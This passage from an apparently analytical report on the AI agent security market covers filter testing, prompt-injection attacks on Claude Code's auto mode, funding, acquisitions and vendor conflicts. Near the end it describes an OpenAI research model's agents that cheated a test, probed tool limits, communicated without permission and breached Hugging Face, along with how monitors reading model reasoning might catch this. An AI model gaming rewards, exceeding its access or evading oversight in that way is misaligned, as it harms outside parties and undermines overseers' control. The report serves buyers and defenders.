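| Four filters under adaptive attack | AI developers and universities | The researchers, who revised them | 71–94% of attacks succeeded with a Gemini agent | Measured as lost work |

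The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each test used different attacks and measured success differently. But they show why a claim like "99% effective" means little unless the reader knows who chose the attacks and whether they could revise them.

Some evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge their interests. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commits in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to say when a developer has paid for an evaluation and to publish the share of its income that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 38% of its revenue came from personal donations by these employees (32% from Anthropic's staff and 6% from OpenAI's). Such links may still affect its judgement, but readers know about them. Buyers could ask security laboratories for the same figures.

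### Two programmes that vendors don't commission

In March 2026, two laboratories announced comparisons of AI security products without a commission from any vendor. SecureIQLab (2026) says it funds its own programme and that no vendor designed the criteria. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including Check Point's Lakera, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, Google's Model Armor and a product from F5.

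The plan's 24 attack scenarios include instructions hidden in documents, attempts to extract confidential data, and false information planted to influence a business decision. Testers use both automated scripts and manual attacks, and repeat each test several times. They begin with each vendor's recommended default settings, which many customers would use.

Another eight scenarios test for false alarms. A product must allow a security training text that discusses prompt injection, a quoted attack that an analyst wants to study, and a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. These are sensible choices, since filters are known to flag harmless writing about security.

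A product scores 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, 25% for logging it without blocking it, and 0% for doing neither. An average of 75% could therefore describe a product that blocked every attack but logged none, or one that blocked and logged three quarters of them and missed the rest. A customer worried about theft would much prefer the first, so the breakdown matters more than the total.

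The programme has a scenario for unsafe tool use, but it also excludes products that are purely firewalls for agents or MCP servers, and those that find risky settings without blocking anything. A high score would therefore be better evidence that a product filters text well than that it supervises an agent's actions well.

Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and SecureIQLab retests a product if its vendor proves there was a configuration error. Vendors can withdraw only for limited reasons, such as a product that isn't generally available. The report lists vendors that withdraw as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published", so readers can see that a result is missing. But vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing, so SecureIQLab has some reason to keep them happy. One of the 18 vendors, F5, had already hired it for a separate test.

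SecureIQLab scheduled the individual reports and a comparison of all 18 products for July 20, 2026. A buyer considering one of them can ask the vendor for its SecureIQLab result, and has reason to ask why if the vendor offers only a test it commissioned itself.

The other laboratory is NSS Labs (2026), which has long tested firewalls and other security equipment. Its programme for "AI protection systems" covers seven areas, including malicious prompts, data leaks, delay and agents' use of tools, which most earlier tests did not cover. NSS Labs plans hundreds of thousands of tests, many of them variations on the same scenario. It expected to publish its method in April 2026 and invited comments from companies and vendors first.

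Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is the programme's lead partner. Security vendors have also helped shape the laboratory's thinking. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which all sell filters, supported the laboratory's paper on how to test them. Their engineers know the technology well but may prefer tests that suit their own products, so the published method deserves as close a look as the scores.

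### Zero per cent and two thirds

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios. Trajectory Labs kept the attacks secret from Anthropic and ran every scenario ten times against three Claude models. No attacks succeeded in auto mode. Against OpenAI's competing coding agent, with its own automatic review switched on, attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts.

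On August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that made Claude Code, running in auto mode, execute his code on the user's computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each and succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four out of five, or 10 out of 15.

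Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate. If they had been independent tests of a single attack, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive." Even 38% would be a serious failure, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

The results don't contradict each other because, as Crosley points out, Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. By the rule of thumb for failed attacks, the success rate on one model is below about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count, or below about 4% if each scenario counts only once. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Rehberger was trying to get past auto mode on Opus 5.

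The commissioned test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. With no permission checks at all, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, there were only about two successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that the results mainly measure the models, which had become good at resisting these attacks.

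Other tests give a better idea of what the classifier does.

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Dangerous actions or attacks that got through |
|---|---|---:|
| Planted instructions, 720 attempts per model | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 0% |
| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions, after repairs | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| One targeted attack, 15 runs | Rehberger | 67% |

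The third test compared auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, the gap suggests that auto mode can improve on routine human approval, even if it fails against a determined attacker.

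When Rehberger reported his attack, Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and, by his account, described it as a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort classifier. In its announcement, Anthropic also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But a buyer who remembered only the 0% would probably expect more protection than that.

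### Is this a market for lemons?

If buyers can't tell good security from bad, vendors may have little reason to provide good security. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars, where only the seller knows whether a car is a lemon (American slang for a bad one).

Suppose half of the text filters on sale are good and half are bad. A good filter is worth $100,000 a year to a customer and costs the vendor $80,000 to provide. A bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value:

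0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $60,000.

At that price, the good vendor loses $20,000 on every sale, so it either leaves the market or cuts quality. Customers eventually realise that only bad filters remain and won't pay more than $20,000. Nobody sells a good filter any more, even though customers would have paid more than it cost the vendor. In this example, good vendors can stay only if at least three quarters of the filters on sale are good.

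A test can solve the problem if bad products fail it. Suppose 99% of good filters pass a test but only 10% of bad ones do. A pass then raises the chance that a filter is good from 50% to 91%, and a customer would pay up to about $93,000. But if 90% of bad filters pass instead, a pass raises the chance to only 52%. The customer would pay up to about $62,000, which still doesn't cover the cost of a good filter.

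Fixed lists of attacks can resemble the second test because they may include attacks that fail even without a filter, as one did against Nasr and colleagues' GPT-5 Mini agent. A vendor that spends heavily on resisting adaptive attacks gains nothing from such a test.

A company may never find out that its security filter missed an attack, whereas someone who buys a used car soon notices a bad engine. A year without known incidents can mean that the filter worked or that nobody attacked. Customers can more easily compare prices, dashboards and the number of supported platforms, so vendors have good reason to compete on those instead.

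Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, security vendors may not know how well their products work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues thought their own filter was nearly perfect until they tested it against stronger attacks. A vendor in that position can make a false claim in good faith, and requiring it to disclose everything it knows wouldn't help the buyer until someone has run a harder test.

Older security markets don't fit the theory neatly either. In November 2025, NSS Labs published tests of seven well-known business firewalls, whose security scores ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%. Customers were evidently still buying some weak products after decades of competition, which fits the theory. But good products had survived too, perhaps because buyers also rely on reputation, past experience and contracts.

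Publishing the results also led to improvements. NSS Labs had rated the Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet firewalls "Caution" because attackers could get past them by disguising traffic. Both companies released fixes, and within three weeks NSS Labs had retested the firewalls and changed the rating to "Recommended". Vendors could fix only the flaws that the laboratory had tested for, but they might not have fixed even those if the results had stayed private.

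### What buyers can find out for themselves

Buyers of agent security products have other ways to judge quality, and the simplest is a trial. A company can run a filter on its own email and documents without letting it block anything, then count the false alarms. Unlike a vendor's figure, the result describes the company's own traffic. If the filter flags 200 of 20,000 harmless texts, its false positive rate is close to 1%.

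A trial shows much less about recall, because few attacks may occur while it lasts. The number of blocked actions doesn't measure recall either. Anthropic reports that auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the product does useful work. Without knowing how many of those refusals were correct, a buyer could equally read the figure as a measure of needless interruptions. The buyer has to plant its own attacks to measure recall.

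Public benchmarks make such testing cheaper. Anyone can run AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks with and without a product, and outsiders such as Liu have used the benchmark to find large differences between free classifiers. But a vendor can train on a public benchmark, as PIGuard's training data showed. Private tests like Gray Swan's reduce this problem, though buyers have to trust the tester.

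A large buyer, such as a bank with its own red team, can go further by attacking a copy of its own agent, revising the attacks when they fail, and making the purchase depend on the result. This is much closer to what a real attacker would do, and the vendor can't prepare for the particular attacks. The test also shows whether the product can monitor the tool calls the bank cares about. A vendor that expects several customers to test this way has a reason to build a product that withstands such attacks.

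A large buyer's tests help smaller companies only if they buy the same product and the tests lead to improvements for every customer. Smaller companies usually won't learn the results, because a bank has little reason to publish the weaknesses of a product it has just installed. A small company without a red team can still hire a contractor to spend a few days attacking its most powerful agent, first with the product switched off and then with it on. Comparing the results shows how many attacks succeeded against the agent alone but failed when the product was on.

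## Funding, acquisitions and competition with established vendors

Established security vendors have bought many of the startups that first sold protection for AI systems, and investors keep funding new ones. Less of this money goes towards protecting agents than commonly cited totals suggest. A customer who buys from a startup may well have a different supplier by the time the contract is due for renewal.

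### The 2025 acquisitions

Eight large security vendors spent more than $2.0 billion in 18 months on startups that protect companies' AI, according to *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which the research firm Forrester published before November 2025. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Check Point bought Lakera, CrowdStrike bought Pangea, F5 bought CalypsoAI, Cato Networks bought Aim Security and Tenable bought Apex Security.

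The individual prices add up to more than $2.5 billion, but several are estimates. For example, Forrester puts Protect AI's price at $650 million, while Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) uses a widely reported figure of about $500 million.

Forrester says the acquirers wanted skilled staff, a product they could sell quickly and early customers among the largest companies. Above all, they didn't want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. A high acquisition price is therefore weak evidence that a product worked well. The startups had reason to sell because customers' security budgets were under pressure and a small company can't easily build and staff a separate operation for each country that demands one.

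At that point, Forrester still described generative AI as the current problem and agents as the next one. The startups that raised money in 2026 prioritized agents.

### New startups in 2026

Straiker raised $64 million in June, bringing its total to $85 million (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). Zenity raised $125 million in August (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*). AIR raised $50 million in September, and Rein raised $25 million in October. The four rounds total $264 million, a little over half of what CrowdStrike reportedly agreed in November to pay for two similar startups.

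These are small companies. Zenity had 230 employees in August, and Rein had 31 in October, according to Orbach. Rein says its revenue has grown eightfold since January, but it launched publicly that month and probably had very little revenue then.

Some of the investors belong to companies that might also buy the products. Straiker's backers include the investment arms of Citi and the software company Workday. SoftBank Corp.'s security chief praised Zenity's product in the announcement of a funding round that included a SoftBank fund. Such investors can give a startup its first large customers, but their endorsements are less independent than they look.

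Funding is going to fewer companies. According to DataTribe figures reported by Help Net Security, rounds of $100 million or more made up 81% of all venture capital in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of seed rounds (a startup's first substantial investment) in cybersecurity fell slightly. In the third quarter, cybersecurity funding rose by about half even though the number of deals fell at every stage. The firm Pinpoint counted 62 seed and Series A rounds that quarter, which averaged almost $19 million each.

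### What the totals count

Most of the large figures in circulation mix protection for agents with other businesses.

| Total | What it counts | Share that protects agents |
|---|---|---|
| $3.6 billion | All the money ten startups had raised by March 2026 | About $238 million went to specialists |
| $392 million | Six rounds announced around a conference in March 2026 | About $120 million |
| $855 million | Crunchbase's count of seed rounds for AI-focused security startups | Not separated |
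| $414 million | Money for AI and language model security, 2024–2025 | Not separated from protection for models and chatbots |
| More than $2.0 billion | Forrester's eight acquisitions | Not separated from protection for models and chatbots |
| $96 billion | All cybersecurity acquisitions in 2025 | A small part |

The $3.6 billion is Software Strategies Blog's own sum for ten "agentic AI security" startups. Cyera, which protects sensitive data, had raised $1.7 billion of it, and Saviynt, which manages access to company systems, had raised almost $1.1 billion. Torq, 7AI and Dropzone AI had raised another $555 million, but they use AI to do ordinary security work. Astelia, which looks for weak points in a company's systems, had raised $35 million. The other four, Noma Security, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet Security, had together raised less than 7% of the total. Cyera and Saviynt also do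 some work on agents, so the share of funding for agent security is higher than these four companies' share, but it can't be calculated from the funding figures.

The $392 million also includes funding for companies whose main business isn't securing AI agents. The blog counted six funding rounds around the time of RSAC, the security industry's largest conference. Oasis Security, which controls the access of agents and other programs, raised $120 million. XBOW, whose AI attacks customers' systems to find weaknesses, also raised $120 million. Most of the rest went to companies that automate security work.

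The $414 million figure is more relevant here. It comes from a separate analysis by Software Strategies Blog, which used Crunchbase data on 175 startups that had raised a Series A, B or C round, so it excludes startups with only seed funding. The analysis also ends in December 2025, before the rounds for Straiker, Zenity, AIR and Rein.

Products that secure MCP servers drew even less funding. Four startups had raised about $40 million by March 2026, according to the blog, and a third of that went to Operant AI in 2024, before the company turned to MCP security. Runlayer, one of the four, raised another $30 million in June.

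### How much customers are buying

Surveys suggest that companies plan to spend more on AI security but have bought little protection for agents so far. In *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 87% expect higher security spending, and their seven most common priorities for 2027 all involve AI. But the most common top priority was using AI to automate security operations, and only some put securing their own AI first.

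The consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026. Only 23% monitored or logged their agents' activity, and fewer than 20% had adopted tools that detect prompt injection. A research firm's figures in SiliconANGLE (2026) show a similar gap, with 37% of organisations using or testing agents, 20% having no controls designed for agents, and only 3% having broad ones.

Investors tend to see unmet demand for products that secure AI agents. *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security*, by Storm, Bartus and Wang, reports that 78% of the 45 security leaders surveyed by the venture capital firm Felicis in spring 2026 had a separate budget for securing AI. It was usually between $100,000 and $1 million, enough for a few products at most. What investors see as unmet demand might also mean that many companies aren't yet convinced they need these products, or are waiting for their existing vendors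 to add them.

### The main deals

CrowdStrike and F5, which both bought AI security startups in 2025, were buying again by the end of 2026.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Price | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Forrester; other reports say about $500 million |
| 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Forrester's approximate figure |
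| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Forrester's approximate figure |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Forrester |
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Forrester |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed | – |
| April 2026 | Cisco | Astrix | $400 million | Reported by Felicis |
| 2026, closed in September | Cyera | Oasis Security | $1 billion | Reported by Software Strategies Blog |
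| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million | Press report |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Zscaler | $43.9 billion | Announced by the companies |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Announced by F5 |

Excluding Zscaler, the 2026 deals with a known price total about $2.6 billion. Forrester's eight deals cost roughly the same amount, but over about twice as long a period.

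*CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that about four-fifths of that price was for Fiddler. Developers use Fiddler to test an agent before release and to trace which step went wrong. Once the agent is in use, Fiddler's own models filter its prompts and outputs, which the company says adds less than 80 milliseconds of delay. Dreadnode, which audited how often AI models cheat on hacking exercises, tests agents with more than 100 attack techniques and looks for flaws in the MCP servers they use.

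CrowdStrike had already bought Pangea to detect and respond to threats against AI, so some of these functions may overlap. F5 likewise bought CalypsoAI, which makes a text filter, and about a year later agreed to pay nearly four times as much for Zenity, which tracks what agents are doing.

The Zscaler deal is far larger because Zscaler is an established network security company. CrowdStrike's software monitors what happens on a device or in a cloud application, while Zscaler's controls what a person or program can connect to. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike wants to combine the two so that security teams can see both what an agent did on a device and what connections it made. In the calendar attack, for instance, the device's record might show the assistant opening the contracts, and the network's record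 might show the contracts being sent out.

Protecting AI agents is part of CrowdStrike's case for acquiring Zscaler for $43.9 billion, but most of that price is for a business that already secures employees' ordinary connections. Counting the full price as spending on agent security would make the agent security market look many times larger than it is. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*, describes the purchase as a challenge to Palo Alto Networks, which competes with both companies.

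Several buyers aren't established security vendors. Cyera is a startup. Anaconda, which supplies tools to programmers, bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In October, Anthropic bought Opaque Systems. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, explains that Opaque lets AI systems work with sensitive data while the computer's hardware keeps it protected. That protection doesn't help decide whether an agent should send someone a contract.

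### Startups, established vendors and AI developers compared

A customer can now get protection for its agents from a startup, the vendor that already secures its computers or the company that makes the agents.

| | Startups | Established vendors | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they can observe and block | Wherever the customer installs or connects the product | Devices, networks and logins that they already protect | Inside their own models and agents |
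| Data from existing customers | Little, but specific to agents | A lot, mostly about people and ordinary programs | Use of their own agents, as far as contracts allow |
| Rival platforms | Usually several | Usually several | Mostly their own |
| Speed | Can design a product around agents from the start | Often buy a product, then need time to integrate it | Can release protection together with the agent |
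| Price | Usually a separate contract | Can bundle it with other products | Often included with the agent |
| Independence from the model | Usually independent | Independent, unless they also sell models | They protect and judge their own product |

An AI developer is best placed to observe its own agent and block its actions. Anthropic's auto mode checks each action before Claude Code takes it, and Google added classifiers and confirmation requests to Gemini. Developers can also train the model to resist attacks, which no outside vendor can do with a proprietary model.

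CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian works from the outside, mapping a company's agents and checking that they meet security standards. In November, CrowdStrike added an "AI Kill Switch", which lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. Someone has to notice the problem and activate the switch, so it would be useful against an agent that misbehaves for hours, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but wouldn't prevent a theft that takes seconds. CrowdStrike calls the switch a first step towards broader enforcement.

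Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS, which includes technology from Protect AI, finds agents and monitors their tools and permissions. Startups can offer similar functions, but they must first persuade customers to install another program or connect another outside service to their data.

Established vendors have records from thousands of corporate customers, which help them recognise stolen passwords, known malware and suspicious addresses. They have less experience of what agents normally do, and F5 plans to train Zenity's models to learn this from the traffic it sees. More data may help less than vendors hope, because detectors trained on one agent can do much worse on another.

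Many companies run agents on more than one platform. A company that uses Claude Code for programming and another vendor's agent for sales can't rely on Anthropic's protections for both. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents, is meant to give each agent suitable guardrails and access to data. These controls help only with the agents a company runs on Frontier. An outside product can cover agents on several platforms, though each platform's vendor decides how much activity the product can monitor and block.

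Startups were first to sell many of these products, and established vendors then bought the startups. PitchBook analyst Dimitri Zabelin says in Axios' *Cybersecurity's new race* (2026) that small companies have limited time to win customers before the large ones adapt. Buying a startup lets a vendor announce a product quickly, but integrating it with the vendor's other products takes longer. An AI developer avoids much of this work because it can change the agent and its protection in the same release.

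**Bundled pricing.** Established vendors can add a product to a contract the customer already has. CrowdStrike plans to sell its own and Zscaler's products under one contract, which would help CrowdStrike reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't buy from it today. Microsoft sells Agent 365, its product for managing and securing agents, for $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for a company with 1,000 users.

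A bundled product can win customers even when a competing product works better. Suppose a startup's product costs $150,000 a year and prevents 80% of the losses from attacks, while a module from the customer's existing vendor costs $30,000 and prevents 60%. The startup's product prevents another 20% of losses for an extra $120,000, so it is the better purchase only if the company would lose more than $600,000 a year without either product. Customers rarely know either percentage, so they can compare the prices much more easily than the protection.

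**Independence.** An AI developer has an incentive to find its own agent safe. It may also miss problems that an outsider would look for. For example, OpenAI's staff dismissed an early alert before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Outside vendors don't have that conflict, but they have others. Microsoft and Google sell both models and security products. According to Otto, Zenity's researchers co-lead the OWASP list of threats to agents, which vendors use to organise their sales material. After F5 buys Zenity, it will employ some of the people who decide what belongs on that list.

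BCG's survey offers some evidence of which vendors customers prefer. Security leaders favoured AI developers for security tools with built-in AI, closely followed by large vendors such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Fewer than 40% used cloud providers or startups. But the question covered AI for security work as well as protection for AI, and BCG's examples of AI developers' products were general services that let any program use a model. The result therefore doesn't show that companies trust OpenAI to supervise its own agents.

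The same survey found that most security leaders had already reduced the number of vendors they use in 18 of 24 product categories. Axios expects many large companies to be slow to drop their existing vendors for young startups. Both points favour established vendors, even where a startup has a better product.

### Which products will become features

Jonathan Care of the research firm KuppingerCole, interviewed in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), expects model scanning, lists of the components in an AI system, and most posture management to become features of larger products. He says standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time" and will move into network gateways and the AI developers' own protections. He expects the category of products that decide what an agent may do as it works, taking into account whom it is acting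 for, to survive.

Care bases this on the history of fraud detection, a market he helped define as an analyst at Gartner. At first, vendors sold separate tools to recognise a customer's device, apply rules or spot unusual behaviour. Fraud detection became a market of its own when buyers needed to combine these signals and approve or refuse a payment immediately. An agent's tool call poses a similar problem. A text filter may rate an invite as slightly suspicious, and an access product may show that the assistant can open the contracts, but something has to combine these signals before the email goes out.

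His view of text filters fits the deals well, since Check Point and F5 now sell Lakera's and CalypsoAI's filters as their own AI Guardrails. But the deals came before his forecast, so they only weakly support it. Filters also do poorly against attackers who can adapt, which is a better reason to believe him.

The evidence on model scanning and posture management is less clear. Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, which both checked models, sold for some of the highest prices on Forrester's list, so a buyer can pay a lot for a product that ends up as a feature of a larger one. Noma Security, which focuses on posture management for agents, had raised $132 million by March 2026. That shows investors still saw value in the category, but they would also profit if a larger vendor bought Noma.

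Zenity is the best test of the last part of Care's forecast because its products judge agents' actions against their purpose as they work. F5 agreed to buy Zenity about five weeks after the interview appeared. Care was talking about products, and F5 could keep selling Zenity's separately, though the deal would count against him if "surviving" meant that independent companies will sell these products. If companies that use none of F5's other products are still buying Zenity's in two years, that would support his forecast.

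Larger vendors are apparently buying the products Care expects to survive as well as the ones he expects to disappear. His own examples of consolidation include Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's of Apono and Check Point's of Cyata. All three startups control what access people or programs get, which is close to the decision he thinks will support a lasting category.

### The case for staying independent

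Storm and colleagues think a startup can still win this market. They argue that established vendors designed their products for human users and predictable programs, while an agent may exist for only a few minutes, act for someone else and take instructions in ordinary language. Protecting agents would therefore require a new design, and startups that began with one would be hard to catch. They also think a company whose product controls what agents may do can add text filtering later more easily than a text-filtering company can add those controls.

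Neutrality can also be a practical advantage for startups. A startup that sells neither models nor network equipment has little reason to favour one supplier's agents, so it can look for weaknesses in all of them and tell the customer which is safest. An AI developer would be reluctant to recommend a competitor's agent.

The security leaders in Felicis's survey seem to agree, naming new startups most often as the likely source of the dominant product. 80% wanted to evaluate one within the year, and they mentioned companies including Zenity, Noma, Onyx and Runlayer. But 45 people are a small sample, wanting to evaluate a product is very different from buying it, and Felicis has invested in Runlayer. BCG's larger survey found that startups trailed well behind in actual use.

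Storm and colleagues' main precedent is Wiz, a startup that became a leader in cloud security despite competition from much larger vendors. Wiz supports their view that a newcomer can build the better product, but it didn't stay independent, as Google bought it for $32 billion in March 2026. Google also runs one of the clouds that Wiz protects, so Wiz's customers on rival clouds now depend on a competitor of their cloud provider.

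They also read Cisco's $400 million purchase of Astrix as proof that Astrix was more than a feature. But the price alone can't show that. Forrester estimates that Cisco paid about $500 million for Robust Intelligence, and Care expects that company's main function, checking models, to become a feature.

In August, Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, told Fortune that the startup had a rare chance "to really build a massive company". Four months later, it agreed to sell. Investors seeking a profit may welcome a buyout offer, even if customers would prefer a neutral supplier.

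### What a sale means for the customer

An acquisition can improve a startup's product, because the new owner may have more engineers, round-the-clock support and access to traffic that the startup couldn't see. Forrester expects these startups to be easier to absorb than most, since they are small, have few products and mainly run in the cloud. It still warns customers not to expect everything to work together on the first day.

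Acquisitions can take a long time to close. F5 expects to complete its purchase of Zenity between January and March 2027, and CrowdStrike expects to complete the Zscaler deal between August 2027 and January 2028. The companies remain separate until their deals close, so a customer whose Zscaler contract expires in spring 2027 would have to decide whether to renew before CrowdStrike can deliver the combined product.

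Continuity is a bigger concern for customers who chose a startup for its independence. Software Strategies Blog points out that Protect AI's plans now depend on Palo Alto's strategy rather than on what its first customers wanted. Protect AI's free toolkit, LLM Guard, has not been maintained since July 2026. The sale to Palo Alto may not be the reason, but companies that built the toolkit into their own software now have to maintain it themselves or replace it.

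Support for competing products may also weaken. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, says other companies will still be able to build tools that work with its platform. But a vendor that sells both device and network security has less reason to make a rival's network product work equally well. And a company that owns a testing product, as CrowdStrike will with Dreadnode, may favor its own remedies for the weaknesses it finds. Falcon Guardian is due to turn Dreadnode's findings into recommendations.

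Forrester advises customers to ask which features work now, which will come later, and whether the vendor will bundle AI security or charge for it separately. Customers of a small startup should also plan for it running out of money. They can reduce their risk by keeping their agent inventory, access rules and logs in a form other products can read, and by negotiating the right to end the contract if the supplier is sold.

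### When an AI developer owns the testing tool

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a more specific conflict. The company started in 2024 and had 23 employees when its founders agreed to sell. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo say that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, about 130,000 of them each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The startup had raised only $23.6 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

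OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's automated tests into Frontier, where companies create agents. Those companies could then check their agents for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools as part of normal development, and keep a record of the results. This could get far more agents tested, because many companies would never buy a separate product. Promptfoo's founders also plan to build its technology into OpenAI's models and infrastructure, which an independent testing company couldn't do, so that developers find weaknesses early.

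Many companies use Promptfoo to compare models from competing developers, and one of those developers, OpenAI, will now control it. OpenAI could put more work into attacks that expose weaknesses in Claude or Gemini than into attacks on its own models. It could also give new tests to Frontier's customers first. Nobody has shown that it has done either, but a bias could also arise unintentionally, because Promptfoo's staff would know OpenAI's models best.

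Promptfoo's founders promise to keep supporting a range of models and developers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI has said Promptfoo will remain open source under its current licence and existing customers will keep their support. The licence protects users more than the promises do, because other programmers can continue from a copy of the existing code if OpenAI neglects the tool or changes it in a way users dislike.

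Open-source code also lets customers check for bias. A company can run its current version alongside each update and compare the results for every model it tests. If an update finds fewer weaknesses in OpenAI's models but as many as before in the others, the company can read the changed code to find out why. It may not be able to do the same with the tests inside Frontier, where OpenAI plans to develop the features for large companies.

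## Risks that customers' security purchases do not remove

Some risks from AI agents arise before any customer's security product is in place, and some affect people who had no say in what the customer bought. Others come from the products themselves or from companies' reasons for buying them. Security vendors have a reasonable but incomplete answer to each of these problems.

### Harm that begins in training

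Customers can add protections to an agent only once they start using it. By then the AI developer has already trained the model, which may have learned unwanted behaviors that customers can't remove.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in at Hugging Face partly to training. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customer could have restricted it.

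OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at many tasks and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package used a flaw in the test's interface to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

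Vendors can reply that they sell the kind of protection OpenAI left off during these tests. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when staff ran it on records of the incident. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

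These figures warrant caution because OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident, so the monitor was looking for behaviour that staff already knew about. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little for a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents. If 10% of 30,000 agents would attack the infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 30, and at OpenAI a single agent set up the message board that the others used.

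More alerts might not have helped either. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how serious this was. Only the developer can decide who must stop an expensive experiment when a vendor's product raises an alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

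Ordinary security did help the victim, Hugging Face. KQED reports that the company detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, but only after losing some private data.

### Losses that fall on other people

A company usually buys security to prevent its own losses. Its agents can also harm its customers, its suppliers and strangers, and those losses may not affect what security it buys.

Suppose a product costs $500,000 a year. It prevents $200,000 a year in expected losses to the buyer (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) and $2 million in expected losses to other people. For society as a whole, the purchase is worth

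$200,000 + $2,000,000 − $500,000 = $1,700,000.

For the buyer, it is worth

$200,000 − $500,000 = −$300,000.

A company that considers only its own accounts will turn the product down. Better testing wouldn't change this, because the buyer in the example already knows exactly how well the product works.

Economists call the $2 million an externality. The computer scientist Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard* applied this idea to security. It repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but wouldn't pay even $1 to stop attackers from using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson's other main example was cash machine fraud. Banks in the United States had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain the customer usually had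 to prove that the bank was wrong. British banks therefore had less reason to be careful, and fraud became widespread.

The same thing can happen with agents. In the Salesloft Drift thefts, some of the stolen data came from the victims' own customers.

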